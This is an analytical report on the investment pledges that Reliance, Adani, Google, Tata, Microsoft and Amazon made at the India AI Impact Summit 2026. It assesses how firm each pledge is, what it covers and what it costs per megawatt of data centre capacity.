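# Investment pledges at the India AI Impact Summit 2026

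## The summit, the companies and what an investment pledge is

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Companies used it to announce large investments in India, mostly in data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. The government put total pledges at more than $200 billion, according to the same article.

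In this report, a pledge is any public statement that a company will invest a sum, whether or not it is legally binding. The term covers both a chairman's speech and a signed contract, so readers can learn very little from the size of a pledge until they know what kind of commitment the company has made.

### How a diplomatic meeting became a place to announce investments

The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South and the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised it, with a large trade exhibition alongside the diplomacy. The attendance is uncertain. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a ministry page, gives about 600,000 people, while Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, gives about 300,000. By the close, 88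 countries and international organisations had adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on spreading the benefits of AI.

The Bletchley Park summit had focused on safety, meaning what the most capable AI systems might do and how governments could guard against it. Investment became more prominent at the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it for data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). Much of that total was not firmly committed. It included "intentions" by the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to spend €20 billion, as Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* noted, and financing from the United Arab Emirates that might reach €50 billion. The next day, the EU launched InvestAI, which the European Commission's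 *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) presented as a way to attract outside investment alongside the EU's own money. The €200 billion included a new European fund of €20 billion.

Nolan reported that some policymakers in New Delhi saw the summit as a natural progression from Paris and felt that they were often at a trade fair. TIME reached a similar judgement. Brookings, the Washington think tank, links the move away from safety to a desire in much of the world to take part in AI and a fear of being shut out. Tech Policy Press is harsher, arguing that the main purpose of these meetings is now to give governments and corporations a place to announce ventures.

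India had a practical reason to want such a venue. Its public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a little over $1 billion to spend over five years, converted from the rupee figure in Prokerala's *AI, 5G, data centres* (2026). That is about a hundredth of what Reliance alone pledged. If India is to have computing on the scale its ministers talk about, private companies will have to pay for nearly all of it. Two weeks before the summit opened, the national budget of 1 February offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that sell cloud services to the world from Indian data centres. A summit attended by heads of state rewards companies much more for announcing a large number than for having the details ready.

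### The companies and the ministry

Reliance Industries, chaired by Mukesh Ambani, is India's most valuable listed company. It refines oil, makes chemicals and plastics, and owns a media business and what it describes as the country's largest retailer. Its revenue in the year to March 2026 was $124 billion.

Jio Platforms is Reliance's telecom and digital arm, and Reliance made its pledge together with Jio. Jio had 533.3 million customers at the end of June 2026, according to its offer document, cited in *Jio’s Blockbuster Debut* (Sunny K S, 2026). In August 2025, *Ambani announces Jio listing in first half of 2026* (The Week, 2025) put Reliance's stake in Jio at 66.3%, Meta's at 10% and Google's at 7.7%. Jio's shares began trading on 28 October 2026, making it India's second most valuable listed company after Reliance (Khan, 2026, *Jio lists at 21% premium, becomes India’s second most valuable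 listed firm*).

The Adani Group, chaired by Gautam Adani, has companies in ports, power, renewable energy, airports and gas. Its flagship, Adani Enterprises, builds up new businesses, which now include data centres, and later lists them on the stock market as separate companies. "Adani" in a headline can therefore refer to any of several companies with different shareholders and debts, and a pledge in the group's name does not specify which of them will pay.

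The Tata Group makes steel, cars and much else, and controls Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large software and IT services company. TCS is new to AI data centres. By the time of the summit, it had its first customer for them, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for IT, railways and broadcasting, gave the official totals, which changed during the week. According to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026), he said that what counted was the world's confidence in India's role in AI. That confidence is a separate matter from whether the money will arrive.

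### Rupees, capex and megawatts

Indian companies and newspapers count large sums in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so a lakh crore is one trillion. Reliance's pledge of Rs 10 lakh crore is 10 trillion rupees, which was about $110 billion in February 2026. By the end of March the rupee had weakened to around 95 to the dollar, according to Reliance Industries' *Financial Performance and Review*, and at that rate the pledge was worth about $105 billion. The gap could grow much wider over seven years. Chipmakers generally price AI chips in dollars, so a pledge in rupees buys fewer of them when the rupee falls.

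Indian figures also place commas differently. In its annual report, Reliance reported capital expenditure of Rs 1,44,271 crore for FY26, the Indian financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. That is 1.44 trillion rupees, or $15.2 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power plants and servers. It mostly excludes wages and electricity bills. "Investment" in a press release is a looser term that may include running costs, stakes in other firms, or money that partners are supposed to bring.

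Companies measure the size of a data centre by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The industry uses this measure because power limits how many chips a site can run more than floor space does. The measure is imperfect because some companies count only the power that reaches the computers while others count everything the site draws, and because new chips do far more computing per megawatt than old ones.

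### What the money buys

A data centre's cost has four main parts. Land and the building are usually a modest share, and the building lasts for decades. The power supply includes a substation, transformers and backup batteries or generators, and sometimes the company's own solar or wind farms and the lines to connect them. This equipment also lasts a long time, but it can be slow to arrive, and a finished hall earns nothing without a grid connection. The third part is cooling, which is needed because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Racks of AI chips now run so hot that many new sites cool them with liquid instead of air.

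Most AI models are trained and run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which sit in servers with memory and fast network links. In a site built for AI, this equipment generally costs more than everything else combined and becomes outdated fastest. Companies commonly write servers off over five or six years, but a GPU can become uneconomic sooner if a newer one does the same work with less electricity. A company with a seven-year plan may well have to replace its first chips before the plan ends, in which case some of the pledged money will go towards maintaining capacity instead of expanding it.

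How much a data centre company spends per gigawatt also depends heavily on who buys the chips. Some companies act as landlords, providing a hall with power and cooling, while the tenant, often a hyperscaler (a company such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta that runs very large data centres worldwide), installs its own servers. A gigawatt built this way costs the landlord a fraction of a fully equipped one. Even the sponsors of these projects give only rough estimates of the full cost. Fortune (2025) reported that the French presidency put the cost of a planned AI campus of up to 1 GW at €30 billion to €50 billion.

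### A ladder of firmness

A data centre project goes through several stages between the speech announcing it and the start of operations, and withdrawing generally gets more expensive along the way. For example, an invented company called Malhar Power might say it will build a 100 MW data centre near Nagpur for $1 billion, with the tenant supplying the chips.

| Rung | What Malhar does | What it then owes | What backing out costs |
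|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The chairman names the sum at a summit | Nothing by contract, though a listed company must not knowingly mislead investors | Some embarrassment |
| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | Malhar and the state government sign a statement of intent | Normally no spending at all | Goodwill with the state |
| Final investment decision | The board approves the money for this site, with a budget and a schedule | Managers must carry out the plan, but outsiders usually cannot enforce it | The money already spent on design and land, and awkward questions from shareholders |
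| Financing | Banks sign a loan agreement for $700 million | Fees, regular reports to the banks, and repayment of whatever it draws | Fees on an unused loan, early repayment of a used one |
| Customer contract | A cloud company agrees to rent the halls for 12 years | Working capacity by a fixed date | Damages, and the loss of the customer |
| Construction | Malhar orders transformers and pours concrete | Payment to contractors and suppliers | Cancellation charges, and a half-built site worth less than it cost |
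| Operation | The halls run and the tenant pays rent | Service for the rest of the contract | Most of the $1 billion, less whatever a buyer will give for the site |

Real projects do not always follow this order. Banks often want a signed customer contract before they lend, a board may wait for both the contract and the loan, and a company worried about delivery times may order transformers before it has either. The order matters less than who can hold the company to account if nothing is built. Malhar can change its mind at any point up to and including the board's decision, and would answer mainly to its shareholders. Lenders gain rights under a loan agreement, but they rarely force a borrower to draw the money. The customer contract is usually the first document under which an outsider can claim damages if the data centre is not built.

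Adani's $100 billion pledge is an example of the least firm kind of pledge, a statement to the press. Adani Enterprises sent it to the stock exchanges on 17 February with a covering letter whose subject line was "Submission of Media Release". *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a commitment and a "direct investment", and names Google, Microsoft and the online retailer Flipkart as partners. It mentions no board approval for the sum and no lender. Individual projects within the total may be firmer commitments.

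MoUs are harder to classify, because some do lead to factories and power stations. A chief secretary of Gujarat, the state that made investor summits famous in India, once said that roughly 70% of the MoUs from its summits are eventually realised. Critics put the share far lower, according to The Navhind Times' opinion piece *India’s AI moment now faces its real test*. Much of the disagreement probably depends on what counts as "realised" and whether the share is measured by the number of MoUs or their value in rupees.

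Reliance's accounts contain examples of the financing stage. In FY26 the company arranged about $500 million with the support of South Korea's export credit agency, for general capital expenditure, and about $600 million with the support of Japan's, for its solar and battery factories. Each loan has a stated amount, backer and purpose. A similar loan for a named AI data centre would be better evidence of investment than any speech, even if it were only a two-hundredth the size of the pledge.

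The parts of a large pledge also advance at different times. Malhar might build 20 MW and rent it out, while the other 80 MW remains only in an MoU for ten years. Its chairman could still truthfully say that the project was running. Assessing a pledge on the scale of Reliance's or Adani's therefore requires knowing how much of the money is at each stage, and no single record shows this.

The available records each have limits. Accounts can show that a company could not afford its pledge, but a company with enough cash may still spend it on something else. Comparing the pledged sum with the cost of a megawatt tests whether it fits the promised capacity, but not whether the company intends to build it. Contracts and building sites are the strongest evidence, but less than ten months after the summit they can cover only the beginning of plans that run into the 2030s. For the rest, the best guide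 is what became of earlier pledges. The price of AI needs separate treatment, because Ambani presented the cost of computing as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in India. Reliance could spend everything it pledged without lowering that price, which could also fall steeply even if Reliance built nothing.

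## What Reliance and Adani announced

Mukesh Ambani announced Reliance's pledge in a keynote speech at the summit on 19 February 2026, two days after Adani's press release. Neither the speech nor the press release contains a budget, so the wording matters, and it is looser than the headlines suggested, especially in Reliance's case.

### Ambani's three announcements

FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) contains Ambani's complete speech. Much of it is about what AI could do for Indian schools, clinics and farms. The business content is in three numbered announcements, which he made on behalf of Reliance and an AI business he called Jio Intelligence.

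He first said that Jio would bring AI to every citizen and cut its cost as dramatically as it had cut the cost of mobile data, but he gave no price or date.

Ambani's second announcement was that Jio and Reliance would together invest Rs 10 lakh crore over seven years, starting in 2026. He called the capital patient, disciplined and "nation-building", but did not say what the two companies would spend it on.

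Third, Jio Intelligence would build "sovereign compute infrastructure", which loosely means computers in India under Indian control. The main project is a set of data centres at Jamnagar, Gujarat, where Reliance has its largest refinery. Ambani said that construction had started, that more than 120 MW would come online in the second half of 2026, and that there was a clear path from there to gigawatt scale. He also promised edge computing on Jio's network, meaning smaller amounts of computing placed close to users so that answers come back faster, but gave no sites, capacity or dates for it.

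The remaining item was electricity. Ambani said Reliance had "up to 10 GW of ready green-power surplus", mainly from solar power in Kutch, a dry region of Gujarat, and in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. It is unclear what "ready" means. In May, Reliance was still building the factories whose panels would supply its Gujarat solar park, according to The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet* (2026). Solar panels also reach their rated output only in strong sun, so if the 10 GW is the panels' rated capacity, their average output over a full day and night would be perhaps a quarter of that.

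### What the Rs 10 lakh crore is for

Ambani announced the money in his second announcement and the data centres in his third, and no sentence in the speech connects them. He moved from one to the other by saying that the biggest constraint on AI was scarce and expensive computing, so listeners naturally concluded that the money was for computing. Most of it probably is, but taken literally, the pledge would count any investment by Jio or Reliance over the seven years, including phone masts, shops and refinery equipment. On that reading, Reliance could reach Rs 10 lakh crore by continuing to invest at its FY26 rate, without any extra spending on AI.

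Press reports differed on what the money would be spent on. The Economist reported that Reliance would spend the whole $110 billion on data centres. Voice&Data's *Ambani commits Rs 10 lakh Cr Reliance AI infrastructure push* reported Ambani as saying that the investment would prioritise computing, renewable energy and the national network. The published speech contains no such sentence, so the trade magazine seems to have merged the second and third announcements. Ambani may still have meant this, in which case some of the solar farms that Reliance already planned to build could count towards the pledge.

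In *Digital Services*, a chapter of its annual report, Reliance Industries later called the pledge "a plan to invest" Rs 10 lakh crore in the development of multi-gigawatt data centres for AI. By 30 May, the company was also using the stronger word "commitment" for the same sum, as quoted in The Tribune's *RIL to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026).

The annual report is a better guide than the speech, since a company drafts it more carefully and its directors are responsible for it. The report's version of the pledge is also much harder to keep. If the full sum has to go into data centres, Reliance will need additional money for its refinery, shops and phone network.

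Even the term "data centres" doesn't make clear whether a pledge includes chips, the largest item, because a data centre company may not buy them itself. There is some evidence that Reliance intends to buy them. According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026), Ambani's son Akash, who runs Jio Platforms, told shareholders on 19 June that the group was bringing a first fleet of Nvidia GPUs into use. He said Jamnagar would run entirely on Reliance's own solar power from Kutch. He did not say how much of the pledge would go on chips or solar panels, and he gave no investment total when he described the AI business.

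### Reliance's schedule and sources of money

The seven years "starting this year" could end on at least three dates. In calendar years, the period runs to December 2032. Ambani spoke six weeks before the end of FY26, so if he meant Indian financial years, it could end in March 2032 or March 2033. If it ends in March 2032, money that Reliance had spent before the speech would count towards the pledge.

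Spread evenly, the spending would be about Rs 1.4 lakh crore a year, or nearly $16 billion at the February exchange rate. Ambani did not promise an even pace, so Reliance could leave most of the spending to the last two years without contradicting him, and nobody outside the company could say before then that it was behind schedule.

He also did not say how Jio and Reliance would split the cost. The split matters to investors because outside shareholders own about a third of Jio Platforms and would bear part of whatever Jio spends. In the annual report, the company named only Reliance as the investor. The named builder also changed, from Jio Intelligence in February to Reliance Intelligence in June. Reliance Intelligence is the AI subsidiary that Reliance launched in August 2025. A business with "Jio" in its name may not belong to the telecom arm. Jio Platforms warned investors in the abridged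 draft prospectus it filed in June that it does not control how other Reliance companies use the brand.

That prospectus is the best available evidence on Jio's share of the spending, and it suggests the share is small. Jio Platforms was preparing to sell new shares to the public and proposed to use the proceeds to repay telecom debt and for general corporate purposes, though the sale would have been an obvious chance to raise money for data centres. Its strategy summary lists five items, including more mobile customers and overseas sales, but not building data centres. The abridged prospectus does not mention the Rs 10 lakh crore.

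Even the whole share sale would have covered at most 4% of what Ambani pledged. *Jio Platforms files DRHP for potentially India’s biggest ever IPO* (2026) put the sale's likely size at Rs 350 billion to Rs 400 billion, with Rs 275 billion going to repay debt. Ambani did not tell the summit whether the rest of the pledge would come from profits, loans or partners.

### Whether Reliance filed the pledge

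Indian listing rules require companies to tell the stock exchanges about events that matter to investors. Reliance Industries also files minor news. Three days before the speech, it filed *Reliance Consumer Products Partners with Nigeria’s Leading Business TGI Group* (2026), a press release about a consumer-goods venture.

On the day of the speech, Reliance Industries filed a *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)* (2026), which does not mention Rs 10 lakh crore. It was a notice that executives would attend an investor conference in Mumbai the following week and did not plan to share unpublished price-sensitive information there.

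Reliance may have filed something else about the pledge. A copy of the speech would have added little, since filing it would not oblige Reliance to spend money. A board decision approving a budget would have been much more informative, and Reliance would probably have had to disclose one of this size. Reliance did later file news of a particular project. Reliance Industries' *Corporate Announcements* (2026) lists a press release of 10 June about a data centre that Reliance and Meta would develop at Jamnagar.

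### Why Reliance might mean it

Ambani based his own case on Reliance's existing construction site, energy business and Jio phone network. In June he also told shareholders that Jio had kept its promise, made a decade earlier, to bring broadband to everyone, and that Reliance Intelligence would do the same with AI.

Ambani has a history of very large bets. The Economist calculated that Reliance had put more than $50 billion into telecoms infrastructure since Jio's launch in 2016, and more than $21 billion into its shops since March 2017. It had also committed around $10 billion to clean energy. According to the magazine, Reliance consistently builds first-rate infrastructure, subsidises prices to win customers, and absorbs the losses while rivals suffer. Shareholders could in principle stop Ambani, but one fund manager told The Economist that most would rather he reinvested the cash than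 returned it.

The AI pledge, however, is about twice what Reliance spent on telecoms infrastructure, and it covers seven years instead of roughly ten. The Economist pointed out that the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, which hurts the refining and petrochemical businesses that supply much of Reliance's cash. Reliance's return on capital had also averaged under 8% a year over the past decade, well below its cost of capital.

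The Economist's deeper doubt was about software and talent. It argued that Reliance builds networks and stores quickly but has done less well with shopping apps and may struggle to attract top developers. That is a good reason to question whether the investment will make money, but less reason to doubt that Reliance will build the data centres, because The Economist thinks the company is good at construction.

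### Adani's $100 billion and the $150 billion beside it

Adani's release is more specific. In it, Adani Enterprises described $100 billion of "direct investment" by the group in data centres powered by renewable energy, to be completed by 2035. Some news reports gave the deadline as 2030, but 2035 appears four times in the release.

The group expected this spending to "catalyse" another $150 billion of investment from other firms by the same year. Adani added the two sums to get a $250 billion "AI infrastructure ecosystem", a figure that is easy to mistake for its own pledge.

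Adani named no investors for the $150 billion and did not explain how it had arrived at the figure. It said the money would go to server manufacturing, electrical infrastructure, cloud platforms and supporting industries. The forecast will be almost impossible to check, even in 2035, because if a foreign firm opens a server factory in India, nobody will be able to prove that it would not have done so without Adani.

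The boundary between the two sums is also unclear. Adani said it would co-invest in Indian production of transformers, power electronics and cooling equipment, which would put its own money into industries that seem to belong to the catalysed total.

A bigger problem is that the release's synopsis includes "servers" in the catalysed $150 billion, while the main text includes "server manufacturing". If the total covers the servers themselves, other companies will buy most of the chips, and Adani's $100 billion will mainly pay for buildings, power equipment and cooling. If it covers only the factories that make them, Adani might be buying the chips too.

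Adani also promised to reserve a significant portion of GPU capacity for Indian start-ups and researchers, which would be difficult unless it controlled some GPUs. Most likely, large cloud companies would bring their own servers and Adani would equip some halls for smaller customers. The release does not give the split, which would greatly affect how much capacity $100 billion buys.

Adani said the group would invest "another USD 55 billion" in renewable energy, including a very large battery system, but gave no deadline. The word "another" means this money is in addition to the $100 billion. It is apparently in addition to the $250 billion as well, since the two data centre sums already add up to that.

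Adani's release describes the data centre platform as a single system of generation, transmission and computing, so a substation or power line built for a particular campus could count as either data centre or energy investment. The main power source would be Khavda, a planned 30 GW renewable energy site owned by Adani Green Energy, which has its own shareholders.

### From 2 GW to 5 GW

Adani said the plan would build on the "existing 2 GW national data centre" of AdaniConneX and expand towards 5 GW. AdaniConneX is a joint venture between Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX, an American data centre operator.

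The "existing" 2 GW of data centres probably includes sites under construction and sites that were only planned, and the operating share is unknown. Adani gave both the planned size of Khavda and the part already operating, which was over 10 GW, but it gave only one figure for the data centres, which the synopsis calls a 2 GW "platform". The largest campus in the release was a gigawatt-scale site with Google at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, which the partners had yet to establish.

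Adani also set no date for reaching 5 GW, although it said it would invest the $100 billion by 2035. It did not say whether that money covers only the additional 3 GW or the whole 5 GW, including whatever AdaniConneX had not yet built of the first 2 GW. The cost per gigawatt would be about $33 billion in the first case and $20 billion in the second.

### Adani's partners and its case

Besides the partnership with Google at Visakhapatnam, the release mentions additional campuses in Noida, near Delhi, and a partnership with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune. Flipkart would work with Adani towards a second AI data centre. The release gives no sum, capacity in megawatts or contract length for any of these partnerships. Adani said it was talking to other major companies about large campuses but did not name them.

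These partners are the strongest part of Adani's case. Ambani named no customer in his speech, while Adani could point to two of the world's largest buyers of data centre space. A landlord with a tenant like Google can borrow against years of rent, which makes a large building programme much easier to finance. Adani also argued that it could supply what data centres in India most need through its solar and wind farms, transmission lines, and ports where undersea internet cables can come ashore. The 10 GW already running at Khavda is evidence that the group can build large energy projects.

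But according to the release, the new plan builds on the Google partnership, so that partnership can support only part of the $100 billion. The rest depends on how much capacity Microsoft and Flipkart take, and on customers Adani was still talking to or had not yet met.

It is also unclear whose money counts as "direct investment". If AdaniConneX builds a campus, Adani might count the whole cost or only its own share, leaving out what EdgeConneX pays. The release ends with an invitation to technology companies and "sovereign institutions" to take part, and some of them might bring capital. Adani Enterprises also tends to list its ventures separately once they have grown, so the company paying in 2035 may be one that does not exist yet.

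### The two pledges compared

| | Reliance | Adani |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rs 10 lakh crore, about $110 billion in February 2026 | $100 billion, plus $150 billion expected from others |
| Who pays | "Jio, together with Reliance" in the speech; Reliance alone in the annual report | The Adani Group, with no company named |
| For what | Unstated in the speech; AI data centres in the annual report | AI data centres, with the position on servers unclear |
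| Power generation | Possibly included | A separate $55 billion |
| By when | Between March 2032 and March 2033, depending on the count | 2035 |
| Promised capacity | "Multi-gigawatt", with no total | 5 GW, with no date |
| Customers or partners in the announcement | None | Google, Microsoft and Flipkart |
| First result with a size and a date | More than 120 MW in the second half of 2026 | None |

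Reliance pledged that it and Jio would invest Rs 10 lakh crore in data centres by early 2033, and the Adani group pledged $100 billion by the end of 2035. Neither pledge is legally enforceable, because neither announcement contains a promise to a particular party that could sue for the money.

Outsiders may struggle to track how much of the pledged money is spent. Jio Platforms reports its entire business as a single segment, so any data centre spending on its books could be hard to separate from spending on the phone network. Adani could spread its spending over several companies and joint ventures, and outsiders could then follow the total only if Adani published a running figure.

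Until one of them publishes such a total, the only early test in either announcement is the first 120 MW at Jamnagar. In February, Ambani said that "over 120 MW" would come online in the second half of the year. By June, his son was promising shareholders the first 120 MW by the end of 2026. That deadline covers a small part of the plan, since 120 MW is 6% of a 2 GW site and Reliance says it is building several gigawatts.

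## What Google, Tata and other companies announced

Apart from Reliance and Adani, companies at the summit announced very little new data centre spending with a stated amount. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were linked with pledges of $15 billion, $17.5 billion and $35 billion respectively, but all three had announced those sums before the summit opened. Tata's deal with OpenAI was new but had no stated value. Outside the two conglomerates, the largest new data centre project with a stated cost was a project of about $2 billion by Yotta, an Indian data centre company.

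### What Google added in February

On 14 October 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would invest approximately $15 billion over five years, from 2026 to 2030, in an "AI hub" at Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. The plan includes a gigawatt-scale data centre campus, a landing point for undersea internet cables, new power lines, clean energy and storage. Google announced the investment four months before the February summit, but did so at a New Delhi event that it called a pre-event to the summit.

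Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, described the investment more loosely as "up to" $15 billion, according to The News Minute's *Google to invest USD 15 billion in Vizag data center*. Google and the state's IT department signed a memorandum of understanding for a 1 GW campus the same day.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not increase the company's $15 billion investment figure at the summit. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the company's list of its announcements that week, describes the $15 billion as "recently announced". Some of the press still treated it as news, including Kariappa (2026), who wrote in *AI Impact Summit* that Pichai had unveiled the investment at the summit.

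Pichai also announced America-India Connect, a set of new fibre-optic cable routes that would link India to the United States, Singapore, South Africa and Australia, according to Telecom Live's *India AI Summit*. Google's list doesn't include their cost, some of which may already be part of the $15 billion. The October plan included several undersea cables landing at Visakhapatnam, and when construction of the hub began, Google described that landing point as part of America-India Connect.

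Pichai also announced training for 20 million public servants and support for 11 million students, as NDTV (2026) reported. The Indian government already has an online training platform that supports more than 20 million public servants and runs on Google Cloud, so Google probably meant that its material would be available to all of them, not that all of them would be trained. It published no budget for this.

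The only new sums in Google's list were two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. Both are global, so India will get only part of the money. The full $60 million is 0.4% of the $15 billion.

### Who pays for the Visakhapatnam hub

Other companies are paying for at least some of the buildings for Google's AI hub in India, though Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* presents the $15 billion as Google's own capital.

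One of them is AdaniConneX, which Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX own in equal shares, according to Adani Group (2025). It has an order to build the first 400 MW of the 1 GW campus. Adani's chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, told investors on 29 July 2026 that construction would cost Rs 70 crore to Rs 75 crore per megawatt, Outlook Business reported. At that rate, the first 400 MW would cost up to Rs 30,000 crore, or about $3.2 billion, excluding the GPUs, which the customer will supply.

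AdaniConneX expects to borrow 70% to 80% of the construction cost through loans of about seven years, backed by contracts that should bring in revenue for about ten. The remaining Rs 5,600 crore to Rs 9,000 crore would come from its owners or from a customer paying in advance. If the two owners split all of this equally, Adani Enterprises would contribute roughly $300 million to $480 million. It could then announce a $3.2 billion data centre while putting in 10% to 15% of the cost itself, and rent from the halls would repay the loans.

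In November 2025, Singh gave a larger figure, saying Adani might invest up to $5 billion in the Google project, according to LexisNexis' *India's Adani seeks up to $5 billion investment in Google data center*. It is unclear whether he was counting EdgeConneX's half and the bank loans. In February, the month of the $100 billion pledge, Adani's management declined to discuss the project's economics on an earnings call.

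The other builder is Bharti Airtel, a telecom operator and Jio's main rival, through its data centre company, Nxtra. IndBiz's *Google, Adani and Airtel join forces* (2025), on an Indian government site, reported that AdaniConneX and Airtel would build the infrastructure, including the cable landing point. Airtel seems more likely than AdaniConneX to handle the cables. In its announcement, Google did not say how much Airtel would spend or how the partners would divide the work across the hub's three campuses.

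Google and Adani also agreed to invest jointly in power lines, clean energy and batteries, but again did not publish how they would split the investment. Adani's share could be part of the separate $55 billion it pledged for renewable energy.

It is unclear what the $15 billion covers, but it can't easily include both construction by Google's partners and a gigawatt's worth of chips. At Adani's construction cost of Rs 70 crore to Rs 75 crore per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost $7.4 billion to $7.9 billion without chips or servers. Those would normally more than double the cost, probably taking it past $15 billion even without the cables and power lines.

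The $15 billion is more likely to be mainly for Google's own purchases, with the partners' spending on top. It could also be the cost of the whole project up to 2030, when the campus might be only partly full. In that case, Google's $15 billion and Adani's $100 billion would include some of the same buildings, and the government's totals could count them twice.

### Tata and OpenAI

Tata announced that OpenAI had agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business that TCS set up in 2025. In its press release of 19 February, TCS said it would develop 100 MW at first, "with an option to scale to 1 GW". OpenAI (2026) described the "potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time" and said the project was part of Stargate, its worldwide data centre programme.

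An option normally gives one side a right it can use by a certain date, whereas "potential" commits nobody to anything. Neither company disclosed who held the option, when it would expire, the price, the location or the opening date. The government's list of summit investments has no dollar figure for the deal.

India's World's *Business-to-Business Deals at India AI Impact Summit 2026* calls the deal between OpenAI and TCS a definitive agreement, while TCS called it a multi-year partnership. The two companies gave different figures for how many Tata employees would get access to ChatGPT. TCS said several thousand would, while OpenAI said the rollout would start with hundreds of thousands at TCS alone.

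Tata gave investors much more useful cost figures before the summit. On 9 October 2025, TCS set a target of 1 GW of data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to The Week's *TCS announces 1-GW data centre plan with USD 6.5 bln investment* (2025). TCS estimated that this would cost $1 billion for every 150 MW, or more than $6.5 billion in total. At that rate, the first 100 MW for OpenAI would cost about $670 million.

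That estimate leaves out the chips. On an investor call on 31 October, TCS's chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, said the business plan covered only "passive" data centres, where the customer brings the computers (TCS, 2025). He said TCS might also own computers, but only under special terms with a main customer.

Tata also told investors that it would not build ahead of demand. It planned to add capacity in phases of 100 to 200 MW, each with a main customer, and expected construction to take 18 months once it had the land. Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak, the analyst hosting the call, doubted that customers would commit so early. He said hyperscalers in India tended to sign firm contracts only after a site had all its approvals, and asked whether TCS already had such a contract. Deepesh Nanda, who now runs HyperVault, cited "active interest" and "inbound inquiry" but no signed contract.

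The OpenAI deal matters more because TCS had said it would build only if it had a customer. But the same condition applies to the other 900 MW, so TCS can leave that capacity unbuilt without breaking its pledge if OpenAI never expands and nobody else signs up.

TCS also estimated for investors that India's entire data centre capacity was about 1.5 GW. Four months later, Adani described its own "existing" data centre platform as 2 GW, so a good part of Adani's platform can't have been running.

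### Tata's partner and budget

HyperVault's outside investor is TPG, an American investment firm. TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025), filed on 20 November, reports that the two companies signed agreements to invest up to Rs 18,000 crore in HyperVault. TPG would provide up to Rs 8,820 crore, or about $1 billion, and TCS up to Rs 9,180 crore. The rest of HyperVault's funds would come from borrowing.

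These agreements are firmer than anything Reliance or Adani announced at the summit. They name the parties and the company receiving the money, and a TCS investment committee met to approve them under authority from the board. The partners could still spend less than Rs 18,000 crore, because that figure is a maximum, they will pay it in instalments "over the next few years", and the deal depended on conditions they had not yet met when they signed.

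Tata named a site more than six months after the summit. On 5 September 2026, TCS said HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW, and that HyperVault "and its partners are expected to invest up to Rs 70,000 crore" there. The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026) converted that to $7.41 billion and reported that they "will" invest it, which is stronger than TCS's wording. TCS said the pace of building would depend on customer demand. It named no customer for the campus, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's first 100 MW will go there.

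The Hyderabad budget works out to Rs 70 crore per megawatt, the bottom of Adani's range for Visakhapatnam. The financing also looks similar. If all of the Rs 18,000 crore went to Hyderabad, it would cover about a quarter of the cost, and lenders would have to cover the rest.

HyperVault's overall target is still a little over 1 GW, so the Hyderabad campus is mostly the October 2025 plan with a specified location and an updated cost. Adding the $7.4 billion to the earlier $6.5 billion would count the same gigawatt of capacity twice.

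### Microsoft and Amazon

In December 2025, Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in cloud and AI infrastructure in India over four years. It was the company's largest investment announcement in Asia, according to *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026).

At the summit, Microsoft gave a figure of $50 billion by 2030 for the whole Global South, broadly the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that this included the $17.5 billion for India. The $50 billion may not be an increase in spending. In a list of summit deals for Reuters, Mandayam reported that Microsoft said it was "on pace" to invest that much, which sounds like a description of plans already under way. India may get some of the other $32.5 billion, but Microsoft did not commit to that.

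Amazon's $35 billion is the largest of the three American sums and the hardest to count as AI investment. Roy described it as money to expand Amazon's business in India by 2030, with a focus on "AI-driven digitization". Amazon runs a large online shop in India as well as a cloud business, so the total could include warehouses and delivery vans. Probably some but not all of the money will go on data centres, but the share is unknown without a breakdown.

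On 17 February, two days before Ambani's speech, Roy reported that the Indian government counted the Google, Microsoft and Amazon plans, which totalled $67.5 billion, as part of the $200 billion in investment it hoped to attract.

### New deals, with and without a price

Yotta's project is much smaller than these, but its purpose is much clearer. The company said it would spend more than $2 billion on a computing hub with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. That figure apparently includes the chips, unlike Tata's and Adani's construction budgets, so each dollar would buy far fewer megawatts.

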